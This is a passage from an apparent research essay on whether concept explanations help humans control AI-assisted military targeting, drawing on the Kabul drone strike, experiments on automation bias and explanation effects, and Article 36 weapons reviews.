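The categories for people depend even more on context. The ICRC's position paper describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants them for personal gain, but if he is taking them to help the other side, he is participating directly in hostilities and soldiers may attack him while he does so. An explanation might list "adult", "rifles" and "fence" in both cases.

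Surrender usually involves a gesture that the other side is meant to see, which seems to make it easier to recognise, but there is no single agreed gesture. Belgium, Cameroon and France, among others, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A model could outline the flag perfectly and still not show which meaning was intended. A soldier laying down a rifle may also look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy line to get medical care, and his legal status can change within seconds.

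For these reasons, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks. Swarms of such weapons might strike so many wounded or surrendering soldiers that their use would amount to a denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

The August paper adds dangers beyond the battlefield. Police might adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows such force only as a last resort, and armed groups or criminals might acquire them. The ICRC therefore repeated its call for a ban, worded to cover any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which did not cover anti-vehicle mines, is a precedent. The ICRC's case rests mainly on the risk of breaking existing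 law, so someone could accept it while rejecting the dignity argument.

The ICRC also holds that only humans can reliably assess the context of a gesture. Its examples support a narrower conclusion, that a few seconds of sensor data are not enough. A person with only that data would often be unable to assess the context either. Software that also used intercepted messages and intelligence reports might do better, but an explanation of its output would then have to cover much more than visible concepts. People who have all these sources also misjudge the context sometimes.

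### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

During the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 US service members and more than a hundred civilians. At a September briefing, U.S. Central Command (2021) said its forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks in the 36 hours before the strike. One recurring detail was that the Afghan branch of Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla.

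As many as six drones watched a compound that intelligence had linked to the group. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there, and a man in the compound gave its occupants a bag. The strike team followed the car for eight hours. At 4:51 p.m. it backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a missile hit it two minutes later.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation, which record what analysts saw and how they interpreted it. The official accounts describe people interpreting the video and do not mention a vision model. The table assumes a hypothetical model that listed the right concepts and located them correctly, and whose explanations faithfully reflected what it had used.

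| What the explanation would have listed | What analysts concluded | What it really was |
|---|---|---|
| "White saloon car" | The car from the intelligence reports | An aid worker's car |
| "Package", "adults carrying" | Explosives, because of the "careful handling and size" | Water, and possibly something the size of a laptop |
| "Car", at one stop after another | An "erratic route" to avoid surveillance | Errands, and lifts for colleagues |
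| "Adult", "gate" | A fellow plotter | A civilian at the family's home |

The military itself later reached the conclusion about the packages, according to *Pentagon acknowledges Aug 29 drone strike in Afghanistan was a tragic mistake* (2021). The Corolla was also weak evidence, because the model is common on Afghan roads (The Intercept, 2021).

Everything in the first column would have been true, but the analysts could already see it. An outline around a package would not have shown them what was inside, and they could not have used the concept "white saloon car" to distinguish the Corolla in the intelligence reports from any other. Under the Protocol's definitions, this car could have been a military objective only through its use or purpose, and the images could not establish either. The explanation would have failed the judgement test even though it was perfectly faithful.

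The findings of the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, point to the same error. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021; CIVCAS means civilian casualties), the mistaken assessment came mainly from how people interpreted the intelligence and the car's movements. Said also blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Vergun's *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul* reports that Said reviewed the same data as the strike team but had weeks to do it.

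Said found no violation of the law of war. Human Rights Watch (2021) disagreed, arguing that compelling evidence showed the team had not taken all feasible steps. Their dispute was about what the team should have done to check its interpretation, which a list of visible features also cannot show.

The misinterpretation continued after the missile hit. In a statement that day, U.S. Central Command (2021) took large secondary explosions as a sign that the car had contained explosives. By the September briefing, it thought a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the secondary explosions.

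Video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed in real time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Noticing the child might have stopped the attack. Said told reporters that the child was "100 per cent not obvious" and that an observer would have had to be looking for one, the NZ Herald reported. Software that detects people might have flagged the child if its threshold had been low enough for a small, partly hidden figure. But this would have been an extra detection, not an explanation of why a model had classified the car as it did, and the team would have had at most two minutes to act on it.

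### Missing and contrary evidence

A supporter of concept explanations could reply that the explanations need only show a person what evidence is missing or contrary, and can leave the legal question to her. *A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding* (Daniels and Metaxas, 2022) describes a system that divides the work this way. In its military example, a drone identifies concepts such as types of vehicle, weapon systems and the number of bystanders. It estimates how likely a region is to contain an enemy base and reports this to people, who choose between military action, more surveillance and doing nothing. If the scene is unlike those the system has learned, it prompts a person for help. The case study used indoor scenes, so the military version is only a proposal.

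In Kabul, an accurate list of the visible evidence for "explosives" would have included only packages of a certain size that men handled carefully, with no wires, shells or weapons. Reading it might have made someone ask what else the packages could be. After the strike, Said proposed red-teaming, in which someone has the job of challenging the prevailing view. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes this as a basic safeguard that the military should have had long before. A list of missing evidence would help the person doing that job.

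However, the absence of something from an image is informative only if the camera would probably have shown it. A closed car boot looks the same with or without explosives inside. "No child detected" means little when a child may be indoors or behind a wall, and it could reassure an officer who ought to keep looking.

A list of features also leaves out how common they are among innocent people. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the odds that a car stopping at the watched compound is carrying a bomb are 1 to 50. If the features are independent of each other, each one multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

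ratio = P(feature | attacker) / P(feature | ordinary driver)

Suppose 90% of attackers and 20% of ordinary drivers use a white Corolla, a ratio of 4.5. For carrying packages the figures are 90% and 50%, a ratio of 1.8, and for making several stops they are 80% and 60%, a ratio of about 1.3. Together these raise the odds from 1 to 50 to 10.8 to 50, or a probability of about 18%. An analyst who uses the same three features but assumes that each is ten times as common among attackers gets odds of 1,000 to 50, or about 95%. A probability of 95% might meet the strike team's standard of "reasonable certainty", but 18% plainly would not.

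This is a disagreement of relation, in Baum and colleagues' terms. An officer could raise it if she could see the weight a concept bottleneck model gives to "package". But to set such weights well, developers would need records of real attacks and of ordinary traffic in the same city, and suitable records of attacks are probably scarce.

### When the reasons do not settle the answer

Even an officer who knows all the relevant facts may find that they don't point to a single answer. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses choices in which the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the two are equally good. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a small pay rise for lawyers would settle the choice, but it probably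 would not.

Assessing proportionality can be similar, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Some attacks are clearly excessive, such as destroying an inhabited village to kill one sentry. In other cases, two careful commanders could reasonably reach different decisions about the same attack.

The military advantage of a strike also depends on the wider plan. In the ICRC's example, a force attacking radars as part of a larger operation against an air-defence system may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation. Two identical radars could therefore justify different risks to civilians, although a model's explanation would cite the same antenna and trailer for both classifications. But when an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires selecting the one likely to endanger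 civilians least.

Kozlovski argues that underdetermination poses a problem for the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Other philosophers have suggested that systems should track only good reasons, consider a limited range of them, or rank them on a scale. Even good reasons within the permitted range may not settle a choice, and a scale may require a unit of measurement that does not exist. In his military example, soldiers mutiny over grievances such as unpaid wages, and their commander could negotiate with them or punish them. Kozlovski thinks it absurd to suppose software could calculate the best response.

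Underdetermination is also a problem for tracing. Suppose software recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B, and cites A's age. That may be a good reason, but the doctor can't properly answer for the choice without knowing how the software weighed the reasons in favour of B. The same would be true of software that ranked targets. "Launch tube" may be a good reason to attack one vehicle, but it doesn't explain why that vehicle should be attacked before another.

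Kozlovski accepts that explanations may still be enough to show that a decision did not rest on clearly bad reasons. This matters for vision models, which can base decisions on irrelevant features such as snow and dirt tracks. His argument also has little bearing on identification, since whether a vehicle is a missile launcher is a matter of fact, even if it may be hard to tell.

For weighing, a more modest version of tracking may be enough. The system would exclude the options that the reasons clearly rule out, and a person would choose among the rest. Such software could show an officer several options without ranking them, or decline to make a recommendation. Kozlovski warns that systems that decline could be of little use if they have to do so often. But he also thinks that a person who sees several reasonable options may be discouraged from challenging the one the system recommends,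 and may lose some ownership of the decision.

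## Whether operators judge better with explanations

Kozlovski worries that a recommendation discourages people from challenging it. This is a claim about behaviour, so researchers can test it, along with the rival predictions of Baum and colleagues and of Wood about how explanations affect operators. Most of the experiments so far used members of the public, who sorted birds, reviews or emails. The few with military participants mostly measured how people respond to advice without an explanation.

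### Understanding, trust and catching errors

Studies of explanations often mix three outcomes. A person *understands* a model if she can predict its output, and *trusts* it if she is willing to rely on it. She *catches its errors* if she accepts its output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Only the third outcome shows control over an attack. The VisionLogic experiment measured only understanding.

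DARPA ran a four-year programme on explainable AI that ended in 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes evaluations of whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance. One group of researchers compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues) gives the programme's aim as helping people "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, but more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

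Task performance can mislead too. An officer who approves everything from a model that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without catching a single error. A simple measure avoids this problem:

discrimination = P(accept | model right) − P(accept | model wrong)

Someone who accepts everything scores 0, and someone who accepts only correct outputs scores 1. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept every output, right or wrong, leaves the score unchanged.

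*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that researchers rarely test explanations on people.

### Advice about aircraft

The largest experiment on a military task tested advice without explanations, which makes it a useful baseline. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst after answering, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had been "extensively" tested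 or was still undergoing testing.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. After AI advice, the chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the figures are weak evidence of automation bias, because a switch could also correct a mistake.

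In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences.

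This is encouraging, but military training may not be the cause. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022. Cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of such a large difference in skill.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, about the same as the public's 45.1%. This probably overstates the problem, because the cadets' total seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with a correct first answer. Those rounds would count as rejections, since advice was counted as followed only if a person switched to it. Kahn and colleagues describe limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but the 516 rounds they analysed are about as many as the cadets would have had with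 AI advice of any kind (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, whether it was a human or an algorithm. Testing made almost no difference to how often the matched public sample switched. This fits Wood's view that soldiers can use information about a system's testing well without knowing the reasons for each output.

Other military studies have found reluctance to rely on AI. In an experiment described by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre concluded from realistic simulations that people may sometimes give an AI tool's data no weight. An explanation might therefore have to help people accept good advice as well as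 reject bad advice.

### Pictures that convince people either way

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four visual explanation methods on 950 people recruited online. Grad-CAM and BagNet draw heat maps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of an image to patches from training pictures, so they are closer to region-grounded concept explanations, though they don't name the parts. In one task, participants saw a model's prediction for a bird photograph, with an explanation, and decided whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge.

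| Method | Accepted when the model was right | Accepted when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.05 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.18 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.20 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.03 |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. The experiment shows that the explanations did little to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. It does not show that the explanations caused these errors, because there was no group without explanations. With the names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

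In a harder task, participants saw four possible answers, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM heat maps, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The heat maps gave almost no help when the model was wrong, which is when an operator most needs it.

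People still liked having explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations for high-risk uses only if it were at least 10.9% more accurate. They also rated their understanding of the methods between fair and good, and lowered the rating after learning how they had scored.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and for hiding some of the values that prototype models use. A fuller display might have produced better results, but pilot participants had found it overwhelming to see ProtoTree's full explanations, which had up to ten steps.

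### Explanations as persuasion

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, included a group that received no explanations. They recruited 1,626 people for three text tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

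On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and a confidence score were right 89% of the time. With the words that supported the AI's answer highlighted, accuracy was 88%, which was not a significant difference. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, so they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. These two effects offset each other in the average.

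Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people with explanations did about 5% better than the confidence-score group. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants learned the right answer after each review, so they may have come to rely on the AI less. An analyst who sees a clear picture of a tractor labelled "tank" might also start to rely on the AI less, but fewer mistakes are obvious in blurred infrared images.

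### Two tests of concept bottleneck models

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on concept explanations. The researchers recruited people online and analysed the answers of 363 who judged whether emails were fraudulent and 342 who told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items without feedback, and the model got exactly eight of the ten right. Some people had no help, and some saw only the model's label. Others also saw whether the model had detected each of six concepts, such as "striped chest", and one group could change these concepts and see whether the label changed.

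With birds, seeing the concepts improved overall accuracy compared with no help, while the label alone did not do so significantly. To see whether people were catching errors, one can work backwards from the reported averages. Since the model was right on 80% of items,

accuracy when model wrong = (overall accuracy − 0.8 × accuracy when model right) / 0.2

This gives the figures in the last row below, which could be off by four or five points because the published percentages are rounded.

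| Sparrow task | No help | Label only | Concepts shown | Concepts people could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| When the model was right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| When the model was wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

The benefit came from people accepting correct labels more often. Discrimination was about 0.40 both with the label alone and with the concepts shown, and about 0.49 when people could change the concepts. People without help seem to have done best on wrong labels, where a human check matters most, although the differences there were not statistically significant.

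Concepts did better in the email task. When the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the label. When the model was right, both groups were right roughly 87% of the time, by the same calculation. So concepts can help people catch errors without making them reject good advice. However, the statistical evidence is fairly thin (p = 0.047), and the task used text, which most people know how to judge.

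About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. In the bird task, people changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right, so they chose sensibly but left most mistakes uncorrected. Those who used the controls reached 86% accuracy, though they may have been more motivated to begin with. They were also less inclined than people who saw only labels to rate the model as better than a novice, which would count as a failure if a programme measured success by greater trust.

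The researchers picked bird photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible, and they checked the concept labels by hand. A drone operator cannot expect every concept to be clearly visible or the labels to have been checked.

People may also overlook the kind of error radar classifiers make when they rely on clutter. Participants in *When more precision is worse* (2026) did not seem to care whether a concept explanation suggested that the model had used the background of a scene. An operator may therefore accept a classification even when its explanation outlines a patch of grass.

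Unfaithful explanations can worsen people's judgement, even after the explanations are gone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews experiments in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. In one experiment, on architectural styles, people who had worked with incorrect explanations also did worse on their own afterwards. A trainee operator could learn the wrong cues in the same way.

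### What the averages show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies, covering 7,706 participants, that compared AI advice with and without explanations. On average, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of 0.9 points. The effect was 0.05 and not significant in the studies least prone to bias, and 0.28 in those most prone to it. All the studies involved classification, but Haag did not analyse concept explanations separately.

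Research on images is no more encouraging. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of saliency maps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly influenced results, while features of the explanations had surprisingly little effect. Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that visual explanations did not change people's performance or confidence when they matched images. People who knew more about AI did better on the task but used the explanations less.

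Explanations may help operators more when they also get feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies and compared each human-AI team with the better of the two working alone. Teams given explanations but no feedback scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better partner. Teams given both scored 0.30 above, although the uncertainty interval included zero. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

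Commanders get little feedback on targeting decisions and may never learn that a target they rejected was real. A training range can provide that feedback because the instructors know what each object is. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations would be most useful during the long practice that Wood recommends, and operators would need that practice before explanations could help them in combat.

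Training can also help without explanations. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, 32 analysts became better at telling real images from AI-generated ones after a 30-minute lesson.

### Patriot and Gaza

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Faults in the systems for tracking aircraft and recognising friendly ones contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

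The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and that the crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry considered the classification criteria too broad for the threat Iraq posed. If the screen had listed "descending", "heading towards the battery" and "no friendly reply", the list could have been faithful and still have made the crew more confident in the wrong classification. They needed to know that a friendly jet with a faulty transponder could meet the same criteria, which they could have learned in training but would have struggled to work out in a minute.

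Kahn and colleagues cite the *USS Vincennes* as the opposite failure. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A design that makes crews more sceptical of the system might have protected the Tornado but not the airliner.

Accounts differ on how much people checked targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its partner *Local Call* reported on Lavender, software that marked people as suspected militants. An anonymous intelligence officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

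Kahn and colleagues consider the reports that reviews took only seconds "likely incorrect". Relying on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. But both accounts could be true, since commanders can accept low confidence while reviewers also work quickly. Lavender searched data about people and did not classify objects in images, so the case is relevant here mainly for what it suggests about review time.

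American forces are also speeding up their targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that, with the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a US Army corps needed only 20 people to do targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. It quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds, but that people would always make the final decisions. Kahn and colleagues report that US forces used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war against Iran, in which they attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

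### The arithmetic of attention

A person can check an explanation only if the time allows it. Let T be the seconds available for each target. She needs a seconds to find the object and read its label, s seconds to examine the surroundings for civilians, and c seconds to check each concept, which means reading its name, finding the outline and deciding whether the feature is really there. The number of concepts she can check is

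n = (T − a − s) / c, rounded down

Suppose a is 6, s is 20 and c is 4. These numbers are invented, and probably generous for a blurred image.

| Seconds per target | Concepts she can check | Concepts she can check if she skips the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 3 |
| 30 | 1 | 6 |
| 60 | 8 | 13 |

An operator needs 46 seconds to properly check an explanation with five concepts, such as the one for the army lorry. At 20 seconds per target, she can check three if she ignores the house next door. If one concept is false and she picks three at random, she has a 60% chance of even looking at the false one. Checking the explanation also takes time she needs to work out who else is in danger, which the model cannot do for her.

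At that rate, one person could check about 626 such explanations in eight hours without a break. Suppose a headquarters handles 1,000 possible targets in an eight-hour day. A staff of 2,000 would have 16 hours of staff time for each target, and a staff of 20 would have 9.6 minutes. Either is ample for reading explanations. But if the faster process encourages commanders to handle 10,000 targets, the staff of 20 would have about 58 seconds for each, in which they must also gather intelligence, choose a weapon and do everything else.

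Even unlimited time would not let an operator check what the system left out. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow the options long before a commander knows anyone has made a choice. An explanation of why a lorry is on the target list doesn't show whether the software dropped a better target or failed to detect people beside the lorry.

### Designs that might help

Cutting the list from five concepts to two would reduce the checking time in the example from 46 seconds to 34. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to reduce mental effort, but did not compare different numbers of concepts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites work on partial explanations as a way to reduce overreliance. In targeting, the shortest contrastive explanation is a natural candidate for a partial explanation. However, a short list could leave out the feature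 that caused the mistake.

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that highlighted evidence for the AI's two most likely answers, and an adaptive version that did so only when the AI was unsure. The adaptive version made people less likely to agree with an uncertain AI, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI helps only if a person can then find the right answer. The evidence for both answers appeared together, so the experiment does not show whether putting the evidence against the AI's preferred answer first would work better. On a targeting screen, "company lettering" might come before "camouflage", which would take operators a few more seconds and perhaps cause them to miss some military vehicles.

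A confidence score was the simplest display that Bansal and colleagues tested, and their explanations did not significantly improve on it. However, they had adjusted the review models' scores to match how often the models were right. A targeting model's scores would need the same adjustment, and could become misleading again if the model were used in a new landscape.

An operator could record what she thinks an object is before seeing the model's label. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites an experiment in which "cognitive forcing" (designs that push people to think for themselves) reduced overreliance on AI. Every participant in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the model's label, so those experiments cannot show what difference the order made.

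Comparing a person's judgment with a model's can expose errors. Suppose each chooses between two labels, the person working alone is wrong 20% of the time and the model 10%, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 2% of cases, and these errors go undetected because the two agree. They disagree in 26% of cases (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8), which someone can examine further. Now suppose the person sees the model's label first and accepts it in half the cases where she would otherwise have rightly disagreed. Another 4% of cases then pass with the wrong label, raising undetected errors from 2% to 6%.

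In practice, the benefit would be smaller, because the same canvas cover may mislead both the person and the model. The design also requires a second look at about a quarter of all objects, and a unit with 20 seconds per target has no time for that. But the design uses explanations well, because the operator reads one only when her classification differs from the model's, which already gives her a reason to look for a mistake.

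## Weapons review before use and records after it

An operator with 20 seconds for each target cannot take a second look, but the lawyers who assess a weapon before it enters service may have months, and so may investigators after an attack. They can read an explanation, run the model again and ask an engineer about anything that looks odd.

### What Article 36 requires

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The review covers every treaty and customary rule that binds the state, so it may have to consider human rights law as well as IHL. Few recognition systems would be unlawful in all circumstances, so a reviewer will more often have to work out where a system would be unlawful and restrict its use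 accordingly.

Article 36 binds the more than 170 parties to the Protocol, but lawyers disagree about whether other states must also review their weapons. Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the ICRC, say the requirement arguably applies to all states, because a state that must not use illegal weapons has to find out which weapons are illegal. The United States does not accept that Article 36 reflects customary law, although it has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, thinks every state's duty to ensure respect for IHL requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but not the earlier reviews during study and development.

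Few states are known to carry out reviews. Buchan quotes a figure of fewer than 20 from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), but the real number may be higher because states tend to keep reviews secret. Membership in the Protocol is also a poor guide to whether a state reviews its weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate told the expert group in Geneva in September 2026 that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none.

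A vision model that only advises analysts may also need a review. Buchan defines a "means" of warfare as equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He concludes that Lavender counts as one because it helps people identify targets, even though people make the final decision. Software that maps terrain does not count. On this reading, Article 36 covers the decision-support systems that the Geneva text leaves out. The United States, however, reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare more generally. An Army definition limits weapon systems to components with a direct damaging effect, which could exclude a model that only advises analysts, although the Pentagon's acquisition rules also require information systems to comply with the law.

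### How a review runs

Article 36 prescribes no method, but published procedures have much in common. Reviewers first collect evidence about how the weapon works, how well it performs, and what it does to people and the environment. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the practice of nine states. German reviewers must receive a complete technical description that covers the weapon's intended use, actual effects, reliability and remaining risks. Belgian reviewers can run their own tests. Swedish reviewers can ask for more information if test results do not meet scientific criteria or are hard to interpret. This would be useful if a supplier reported 97% accuracy without describing the test images.

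The reviewers then ask whether any treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon. If none does, they ask whether its normal, expected use would break a general rule, for instance because the weapon is inherently indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering. They do not have to consider every possible misuse.

Distinction, proportionality and precautions are harder to review in advance because they depend on the particular attack. Buchan thinks reviewers should ask whether the weapon makes these rules harder to follow and, if so, attach conditions to its approval. He draws on the legal scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, and gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough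 ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in conditions where it was accurate.

In American practice, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, targeting questions generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because the answers depend on the facts of an operation. This makes sense for a rifle, which does not influence whom the soldier aims at, but it is less convincing for a targeting system, because engineers have built part of the target identification into the system under review.

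At the end of a review, Dutch reviewers can recommend approval, approval with conditions, or rejection, and the defence minister's decision binds the armed forces. By 2017, very few weapons or types of ammunition had passed without conditions. In Belgium and Sweden, reviewers only advise, though Belgian commanders usually follow the advice.

### American, British and Australian practice

The table compares three countries that have published some of their procedures. The American and British entries come partly from the 2017 compendium, so some details may have changed.

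| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | National policy since 1974; not a party to the Protocol | Article 36, since ratification in 1998 | Article 36 |
| Who reviews | Authorised lawyers in each service | Lawyers from the three services, with a further lawyer checking the written advice | Defence lawyers, whom staff must consult at the earliest opportunity |
| Evidence | No fixed list; each service has an independent agency for operational tests | Documents from the manufacturer and the forces; the ministry may run its own tests | Testing and evaluation, with documented risks and limitations |
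| Modified weapons | The Army requires a new review if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects | A 2016 document promises a new review after any change in use or capability | A 2024 guide extends reviews of autonomous weapons from inception through their time in service |

The most recent of these documents, the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), applies to all the department's AI, including decision support. It requires AI to be explainable, which it defines partly as having a "traceable" relationship between inputs and outputs, but it does not specify what would meet this requirement. A log of every image and label would show which input led to which output. A concept explanation would also give a reason for the connection, but a supplier could plausibly argue that the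 log was enough.

Governments have also begun comparing how they review weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, the third in a series, where officials presented their national practices. The exchange is voluntary and creates no common standard.

### Finding a bad reason before approval

Buchan warns that a weapon may have an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians in tests, but that without a sound technical explanation this could be "more luck than judgement". For example, the radar classifiers scored about 99% on MSTAR while exploiting the ground around the vehicles, and a reviewer who had seen only the test score would have had no reason to object.

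A concept explanation could give the reviewer a reason to look further. Suppose engineers explain a few thousand of a model's test results and find that "dirt track" is often among the main reasons for the label "army lorry". They can then photograph the same lorries on and off tracks and compare the model's results. The review should rely on this second test and use the explanation only as the reason for running it. If the explanation was unfaithful and the model does not use the track, the test will show no difference, and the engineers will only have wasted some work.

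Reviewers can also use the follow-up test to set a limit on use. Suppose the test shows that the model mistakes 2% of farm lorries off tracks for army lorries, and 30% of those on tracks. If a fifth of the farm lorries in the original tests stood on tracks, the supplier would have reported an error rate of 7.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30%). In a farming district where nine lorries in ten are on tracks, the rate would be 27.2%. A reviewer could prohibit use in such districts, and commanders could follow the rule because tracks appear on maps. A limit based on something commanders can't see, such as the ratio of a tank's radar brightness to that of the grass, would be much harder to apply.

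Reassuring explanations deserve less weight than alarming ones. An explanation that lists tracks, a turret and a gun barrel may be unfaithful or omit a feature that matters only in unusual scenes, so it is a poor reason to relax a restriction. Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to convince reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, he suggests strict conditions, such as defensive use only, stable and predictable surroundings, or direct human control throughout. If those are not enough, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon. Engineers who want to avoid such limits have an incentive to produce a convincing explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

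### When an update calls for a new review

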